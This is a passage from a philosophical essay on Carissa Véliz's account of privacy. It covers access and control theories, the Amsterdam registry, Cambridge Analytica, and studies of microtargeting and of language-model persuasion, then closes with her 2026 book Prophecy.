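Hernández raises her own objection with the case of a woman who tells a friend about a medical diagnosis. The friend later sells the information to her health insurer. Véliz says he invades the woman's privacy because he causes her to lose it to the insurer. Hernández disagrees, since the insurer, not the friend, gains access, and the friend learned about the diagnosis with the woman's consent. She thinks Véliz can say only that the friend broke the duty of silence, which seems too mild. She therefore proposes that misusing personal information should also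 count as a violation.

This objection works only if invading someone's privacy means gaining access oneself. But Hernández herself defines an invasion as diminishing a person's privacy without her consent, and the friend does that when he tells the insurer. Véliz also describes the duty of silence as part of the duty to respect other people's right to privacy, so someone who breaks their silence does not respect that right.

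Hernández's proposal is more useful when nobody new learns anything. Suppose the friend keeps the diagnosis to himself but uses it to frighten the woman into lending him money. She loses no more privacy, and Véliz's definition does not seem to cover what he does. It also does not seem to cover an agency that reads a critic's file for a good reason and later uses what it learned to pressure him.

### Risk and control

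Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, explains what is wrong with unread collection in terms of risk. On this view, the right to privacy also protects people from having their privacy put at substantial risk. In Lundgren's example, a hacker removes the protection from someone's very personal files, so that anyone can open them. Even if nobody does, it is reasonable to say that the hacker has violated or infringed the owner's right to privacy. A different right would not easily explain why it matters that the files were personal. Lundgren argues only that access theorists *could* adopt this view, and leaves open whether they should.

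Political philosophers have had a similar argument about freedom. Robert Goodin, whom Roberts quotes, replies to Pettit that liberals who value freedom from interference should also care about how secure it is. If so, they can object to the slave's position without a new concept of freedom. Lundgren's view would likewise let access theorists object to the NSA's bulk collection without Véliz's concept of robust privacy.

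But someone can have power over others without putting them at risk. Even if the kind master is certain never to interfere, a republican will still say that his slave is unfree. According to Hernández, Véliz similarly holds that the agencies would wrong people even if they could make the stored data free of risk. Munch objects to Lundgren with the example of Shoshana, who reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she has almost no chance of learning anything true. Shoshana still seems to violate Linda's right. Everyone's privacy is also always at some risk, so Lundgren has to say how large an increase in risk counts as a violation.

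Control theorists seem to have a simpler explanation, that the NSA took away people's control over who could see their information. But Miranda also loses control over who can see her when Sophia buys the device, and Thomson made this objection to control theories with her own X-ray example. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt try to avoid it by distinguishing two kinds of control. A person has "Republican Control", an idea they also take from Pettit, only if others are *unable* to get her information. She has "Negative Control" if she can stop someone who actually tries. They argue that the right to privacy protects only Negative Control, so Sophia does not violate it until she tries to look. They therefore reject an idea close to the one Véliz adopts.

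In their main example, Smith taps his neighbour Jones's telephone while Jones is on holiday for several months. Smith hears no conversations, but he seems to violate Jones's right to privacy. A theory that requires actual access cannot explain this. Munch replied with a version in which Jones could block the tap by pressing a button but chooses not to. Jones keeps Negative Control because he can stop Smith, yet Smith still violates his right.

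Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021), in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, accept this counterexample and suggest, as a starting point, a new definition on which Jones keeps control if Smith's attempt fails because of Jones's countermeasures, Smith's incompetence or random circumstances. This deals with the unpressed button, because Smith's attempt succeeds in that case. But it seems to undermine their original example, in which Smith hears nothing only because Jones happens to be away. Véliz can handle both examples more easily, since Smith tries to invade Jones's privacy in each.

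How Negative Control applies to the NSA depends on whether storing data counts as trying to access it. Not all control theorists side with the agency's critics. In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, Menges (2020) argues that under his source control theory, people whose data went unread lost no privacy.

### The Amsterdam registry

Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept careful records of its population's religion. In *A ticking time bomb*, a University of Oxford article about *Privacy Is Power*, Véliz says that these records enabled the Nazis to find and murder about 73 per cent of the country's Jews. The figure for France, which for privacy reasons kept no such records, was about 25 per cent. The records made it much easier to find people, but they cannot account for the whole difference, since the occupation also took different forms in the two countries. In 1943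 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but most of the records survived. Véliz says the Dutch made the mistakes of collecting too much personal data and having no easy way to delete it in an emergency.

On her definition, the occupiers violated the right to privacy when they used the registry to find Jews. It is much harder to say this of the officials who had compiled it in peacetime. They made it possible for someone to invade people's privacy, but they did not intend to do so themselves. Some of them may have failed to respect the right, if they would have searched the records on an occupier's orders. An official who would have burned the records first did not fail even in this way, although his work was just as useful to the Nazis.

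Véliz could drop the requirement of intention. This would bring her closer to Pettit, whose kind master dominates the slave without intending to interfere. But then Ben would violate Anna's right by putting her diary in a drawer to keep it safe, and every doctor who keeps medical records would violate their patients' right. A republican might reply that power over people is objectionable only when those people have no control over it. Roberts, for example, argues that citizens can be sure of their privacy only if they take part in making the rules that affect it. But rules made by Dutch citizens could not control the registry once Germany had invaded. Lundgren's view does not require intention, so it could count the officials as violating the right, but only if they were already putting people's privacy at substantial risk when they compiled the records.

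It seems better to keep the requirement and accept that the officials did not violate anyone's right to privacy. Véliz herself speaks of "mistakes". Her objection to the registry is then political, that people who store personal data cannot choose who will control it later. The same objection applies to the NSA, even if everyone there has good intentions.

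## Cambridge Analytica: personal data as political power

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality test through an app. About 270,000 people used it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends, and it later estimated that Kogan had obtained data on up to 87 million people. His company passed much of this to Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that advised political campaigns.

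The test scored people on five traits, including extraversion and neuroticism. Kogan's team looked for links between people's scores and the Facebook pages they had "liked", which let the team estimate the personalities of friends who had never taken the test. Cambridge Analytica wanted to match these estimates to American voters and tailor messages to their personalities. The friends had not agreed to any of this, and even the people who took the test had been misled. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in 2019 that the app had falsely promised them it would not download their names.

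A control theorist would say that the friends lost privacy because they had no say in who got their data. On a pure access theory, they lost it only if somebody at the firm learned something about them. Under contextual integrity, the transfer was wrong because information that people had shared with friends, or for research, went to a political consultancy. Véliz can accept the access theory's conclusion and add that the firm violated everyone's right to robust privacy, because it acquired the data to profile them.

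### What the investigators found

In her 2019 essay, Véliz cites Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee who exposed the firm in 2018. Wylie believed that Leave would not have won the Brexit referendum without the firm's interference. Véliz adds that if he is right, the loss of privacy affected everyone in the UK. A year later, in *What Does Privacy Really Mean Under Surveillance Capitalism?*, the introduction to *Privacy Is Power*, she drops the condition and writes that the firm built "a psychological warfare tool" and influenced both the referendum and the 2016 American presidential election.

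The ICO came to a different conclusion about Brexit. It had seized the firm's servers and examined their contents. In October 2020 Elizabeth Denham, then the information commissioner, reported in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Cambridge Analytica and its parent company, SCL, had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some early inquiries about the UK Independence Party's data. *Privacy Is Power* had come out a month earlier, but *La privacidad como instrumento de resistencia colectiva* (Véliz, 2021), a short Spanish version of the book's argument, still lists the referendum among the campaigns for which the firm personalised advertisements. On the ICO's evidence this is wrong, and Wylie's opinion about what decided the vote doesn't change that.

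Her claim about America is partly right. The firm worked for Donald Trump's campaign, but its executives later said they had not used the personality profiles there. The ICO found that the firm mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology, and that some of the firm's own staff doubted the results. Nobody has shown that the firm changed the outcome of the election.

Both regulators nevertheless treated the taking of the data as serious in itself. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed, and the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them.

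### The argument from power

Véliz's political argument can do without the referendum. Set out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Knowing a lot about people gives someone the power to predict and influence what they do.
2. Those who hold concentrated power tend to abuse it.
3. A democracy needs most of the power to stay with its citizens.
4. So privacy is a political good, and even people with nothing to hide have reason to protect it.

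Someone with a secure job and no secrets might accept the premises and still wonder why he should protect his privacy. Véliz's 2021 article appeals partly to his own interests, since his health may fail, or his democracy may give way to a regime that uses old data against him. But he also benefits from other people's privacy, because he lives in a better country if strangers can protest anonymously, vote without pressure and read whatever they are curious about.

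Véliz distinguishes two kinds of power. Soft power, which she takes from the philosopher Rainer Forst, is the capacity to get people to think or do what they otherwise would not have. A supermarket has this power if a loyalty discount leads customers to accept tracking, and the tracking helps it steer what they buy. Forst does not count brute force as power, because its victims don't *do* anything. Véliz finds it hard to believe that an army oppressing a population is not exercising power. She therefore adds hard power, the capacity to get one's way despite resistance, which she takes from the sociologist Max Weber. Her example is Google, which recorded the location of Android users who had told it not to.

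In an interview with Hendrix (2021, *Carissa Véliz*), Véliz follows Bertrand Russell in comparing power to energy, because it too can change form. Google turned personal data into money so effectively that its revenue rose by 3,590 per cent in under four years, and a company with that much money can lobby governments. Véliz says one job of regulation is to keep power from changing form in this way.

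Véliz also draws on two ideas about the less visible effects of power. She takes from the political theorist Steven Lukes the claim that power can give people desires that go against their own interests, and from Michel Foucault the claim that the powerful decide what counts as knowledge about a person. Google, for instance, sorts people by age, gender and interests, and advertisers treat them accordingly, whether or not the label fits. A company can classify people in this way without persuading them of anything.

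### Does tailoring a message make it more persuasive?

Cambridge Analytica sold its services on a specific version of the first premise, that people are more easily persuaded by messages fitted to their personality than by messages written for everybody. The best-known evidence is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017). They used Facebook likes to find extraverts and introverts, then showed each group beauty advertisements written for one type or the other. Women who saw a matching advertisement were about 50 per cent more likely to buy something. But the advertisements reached some 3 million women and led to only 390 purchases, so the absolute effect was tiny. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out that Facebook's own software had influenced who saw which advertisement, so the groups may have differed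 from the start.

Political experiments give tailoring less support. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin and colleagues tested many advertisements in advance and used the results to pick the best one for each kind of person. On one of two policy issues, this beat other strategies by 70 per cent or more. However, using more than one fact about each person brought no additional benefit, which weakens the case for detailed profiles.

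Language models make it easy to write a different message for every reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four issues for a randomised experiment with 8,587 people, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Messages that drew on the reader's demographic and political details shifted opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average, while messages without such details shifted it by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

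Tailoring might work better in conversation, since a speaker can adapt as they go. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts such as the person's age, education and party. GPT-4 with these facts had 81 per cent higher odds of increasing people's agreement than a human opponent without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than humans. This is the most favourable recent result for Véliz's premise, though the 81 per cent measures the combined effect of GPT-4 and personal data, not the effect of the data alone.

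*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, isolates the effect of personalisation. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Personalising the conversation increased its persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade increased the effect by as much as 51 per cent, and instructing it how to argue by as much as 27 per cent. A campaign that wanted to change minds would do better to improve its arguments than to buy data about its audience.

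Even a fraction of a point could matter in a close election if the effect lasted and changed votes. But these studies mostly measured opinions soon after participants were paid to read a message. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections and concluded that the best estimate of their persuasive effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero.

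Véliz's argument still holds despite these findings, but it has to rely less on the power of data to persuade voters. Data also help a campaign decide whom to address and whom to ignore. *Channel 4 News* reported in 2020 that a database from Trump's 2016 campaign listed 3.5 million Black Americans under "Deterrence", meaning the campaign hoped they would not vote. Sorting voters this way requires little knowledge of their psychology, and a government needs none to arrest protest organisers in advance using data, which Véliz calls the dream of any tyrant. She also says that the Stasi, the East German secret police, had files on only about a third of the population, whereas intelligence agencies now have data on nearly everyone.

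Her first premise is therefore strongest when someone already has the power to punish or exclude people and only needs to find their targets, as the occupiers did with the Amsterdam registry. It is weakest for a firm like Cambridge Analytica, which could do little to voters except send them messages.

Some of her statements are still too strong. In the introduction to *Privacy Is Power*, Véliz writes that whoever has the most personal data "will dominate society", and that giving governments too much leads to some form of authoritarianism. Yet the Nordic states keep unusually detailed registers of their populations and are among the world's most stable democracies. She could reply that the Netherlands was also a democracy until Germany invaded in 1940. That is a good reason to fear a large store of data, but it shows that the data make tyranny worse once it arrives, not that they cause it.

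### Why the costs are easy to miss

Véliz uses the term "surveillance delusion" for the mistaken belief that surveillance has no significant moral costs. She says people fall for it because the harm is hard to notice and measure. The benefit is obvious when a camera helps to catch a thief, but nobody can count the people who stayed away from a demonstration because of the camera. She therefore thinks that weighing privacy against surveillance requires judging which values take priority, and that adding up costs and benefits would be misleading. She also argues that surveillance tends to undermine what it is supposed to protect, including security.

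Harms that are hard to measure may turn out to be small as well as large, and people can also overestimate them. Much of the public came to believe that Cambridge Analytica had an enormous effect because of the firm's own sales pitch and a whistleblower's account.

Véliz's comparison with climate change offers another explanation of why people neglect privacy. As Turégano Mansilla explains in *Privacidad en un mundo digital* (2021), her point is that no single act causes the disaster, but many acts together do, and everyone suffers the consequences. Companies face the same problem, because one that invests in security when its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage. A law that binds all companies removes that disadvantage. Véliz told Hendrix that an effort by 5 to 10 per cent of people can be enough to bring about regulation, but she offered no evidence beyond a general appeal to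 history.

The analogy with climate change is imperfect in two ways. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet regardless of how much is already there, while the Friendster study suggests that one more profile may add almost nothing. If so, individual restraint is even less effective for privacy than for the climate. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, whereas a law could have most stored data deleted within months. Véliz is therefore optimistic about regulation, and compares the power of the technology companies to a house of cards.

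### Banning the trade in data

Véliz (2020), in *We need to stop the data economy, before humanity pays the ultimate price*, calls for a complete ban on trading personal data. She argues that even the most capitalist societies ban the sale of votes and organs, and that they should ban the sale of personal data too. Those who hold data should also have fiduciary duties, as doctors and lawyers do, to use them only in the interest of the people the data describe. *Privacy Is Power* also calls for an end to personalised advertising. A shop could still advertise running shoes beside an article about marathons, but not follow a runner around the internet. Hendrix lists other proposals by Véliz, including tougher cybersecurity standards, a ban on some surveillance equipment, better-funded regulators and action against monopolies.

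A ban on trading personal data would have made it illegal for Kogan's company to sell the data to Cambridge Analytica. It would not have stopped him from collecting the friends' data, because Facebook gave that away to attract developers. A fiduciary duty on Facebook would have stopped him, since the company could hardly claim that handing over the data served the friends. But Lina Khan and David Pozen argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that such a duty would conflict with directors' duty to shareholders, who profit from targeted advertising. Véliz's proposals work better together here than separately, because ending personalised advertising would remove much of that conflict.

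Khan and Pozen, like many critics of big technology firms, suspect that talk of fiduciaries distracts from the companies' size. They think the real problem is market power, and that Facebook would have to treat users' data better if users could easily leave for a rival. Véliz concedes much of this. In *Privacy During the Pandemic and Beyond*, she accepts that private alternatives cannot compete on equal terms while everyone stays on the dominant platform because everyone else is there.

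Véliz's account of contact-tracing apps in the same article gives the critics a better example than their own. In 2020 the British government wanted an app that sent data to a central database. Apple and Google supported only apps that kept the data on people's phones, and since nearly every smartphone ran their software, the government had to give in. Véliz welcomed the result for privacy but was alarmed that two companies could overrule a state. The companies' power came from controlling the phones, and they used it to limit data collection.

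Still, breaking up monopolies would not be enough to protect privacy. Data brokers, the companies that buy and resell personal records, compete with one another, and in 2014 one of them sold the details of several hundred thousand people to fraudsters. Cambridge Analytica was also a small company. Competition may even encourage firms to collect more data, if the firm with the best data wins the customers. Market power and the loss of privacy seem best treated as separate problems that make each other worse, which is close to Véliz's own position.

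### Whose privacy, and from whom

Privacy can also protect people who abuse power. Turégano Mansilla draws on feminist theory to argue that power relations have always existed in the private sphere, and that keeping the state out of it has often meant silence about abuse and oppression. She therefore rejects Véliz's image of privacy as the blindfold that keeps justice impartial. Her article opens with a case that supports her argument. The Spanish tax agency analyses large data sets to find wealthy people who pretend to live abroad, and this added surveillance gives ordinary citizens a little more power over the rich.

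Véliz does not have to defend the tax evader, because her conclusion that privacy should keep power with citizens gives her a reason to demand more openness from those with more power. The monograph also includes a chapter on the value of surveillance. But she then needs to qualify the slogan that privacy gives power to the people by saying which people she means.

Evers (2021) makes a related point about the poor, who in practice have less privacy. Homeless people in Los Angeles must answer many personal questions to be considered for housing, and poor women in the United States have to reveal intimate details to get state help with a pregnancy. Ending personalised advertising would not help them. Evers thinks *Privacy Is Power* needed a fuller theory of domination and oppression, and doubts whether its policies are feasible without a deeper change in the economic system.

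Kumar says the later monograph neglects how gender, caste and class combine to make some people especially vulnerable, and gives too little space to how marginalised communities resist surveillance. The review gives no examples, but one is that in much of India a surname can reveal a person's caste, which may expose them to discrimination over a fact they cannot reasonably keep private. The usual account of Cambridge Analytica has the same Western bias, since the firm and its parent also worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria, where weaker institutions may have given voters less protection. These points suggest that "citizens" is too broad a category for deciding who most needs protection, though they do not refute Véliz's premises.

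Firmin DeBrabander rejects Véliz's priorities altogether. He argues in *Life After Privacy* (2020; discussed in Showler 2022, *Book Review*) that democracy depends on citizens taking part in public life, and that restoring privacy is the wrong goal. Véliz can agree that participation matters, but people who fear reprisals are less likely to participate.

### What is new in the argument

Other writers linked privacy with democracy before Véliz. In *Legislating Privacy* (1995), the American political scientist Priscilla Regan argued that Congress had been so slow to protect privacy because politicians treated it as an individual interest, which kept losing to social interests such as law enforcement and efficiency. She replied that privacy has three kinds of social value: nearly everyone wants some of it, democracy needs it, and technology makes it hard for any one person to have it unless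 everyone has a similar minimum. In *Our Privacy Problem Is a Democracy Problem in Disguise*, Morozov wanted to connect the future of privacy to that of democracy, without reducing privacy to a matter of markets or laws.

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is closer to *Privacy Is Power* in tone and subject. Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, describes an economic system in which companies take human experience as free raw material, turn it into predictions and sell these to businesses that want to influence behaviour. Véliz relies on this history, including the figure for Google's revenue. But Zuboff writes mainly about a form of capitalism, while Véliz is just as worried about governments, whose data collection would be dangerous even without a profit motive.

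The claim that privacy has political value is old, and Véliz's account of the data industry is largely Zuboff's. Véliz adds a definition of privacy and a theory of the right to it, which let her say exactly what a company or state has done wrong. She also goes further than Regan by arguing that ordinary people owe each other some restraint, under a duty of reticence.

### From data to prediction

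Véliz's *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, moves from the collection of data to what institutions do with them. In The Maybe's October 2026 interview *Beware the AI Prophets*, she says that *Privacy Is Power* is about the machinery of surveillance and *Prophecy* is about how surveillance feeds "the machinery of prediction". In a passage from *Prophecy* quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *The Perils of AI Predictions*, she writes that companies and governments would be less interested in watching people if they were not trying to predict their lives.

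Véliz argues that a prediction about people is often "a command disguised as description". In *Prophecy*, a podcast about the book, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss a program that screens job applicants. If it rates a man as unemployable, and most other employers use a similar program trained on similar data, they all reject him. The company can then cite his unemployment as proof that the program was accurate, although the program helped cause it.

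This repairs a weakness in the earlier argument. *Privacy Is Power* suggested that companies are powerful because their data let them predict what people will do, but one could object that their predictions are often wrong. In the hiring case, accuracy hardly matters, because the applicant suffers when employers act on the prediction and would suffer just as much if it were wrong. Cambridge Analytica also profited from a forecast that may have been worthless, since its clients paid for the claim that it could read voters' minds. But its clients, unlike the employers, could not make the forecast true, because voters made the final decision themselves.

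Other parts of *Prophecy* are harder to accept. Véliz holds that statements about the future are never facts. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. She could treat arithmetic as an exception, but her political argument doesn't need the general claim, because the screening program does the same damage whether or not there are facts about the future. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz also says that being able to predict what people will do is a sign of "manipulation and tyranny". But most loyal supporters of a party will predictably vote for it again without anyone manipulating them. She notes in the same piece that the Roman Republic fell as Romans became obsessed with divination, but one ancient correlation is very weak evidence that prediction destroys democracies.
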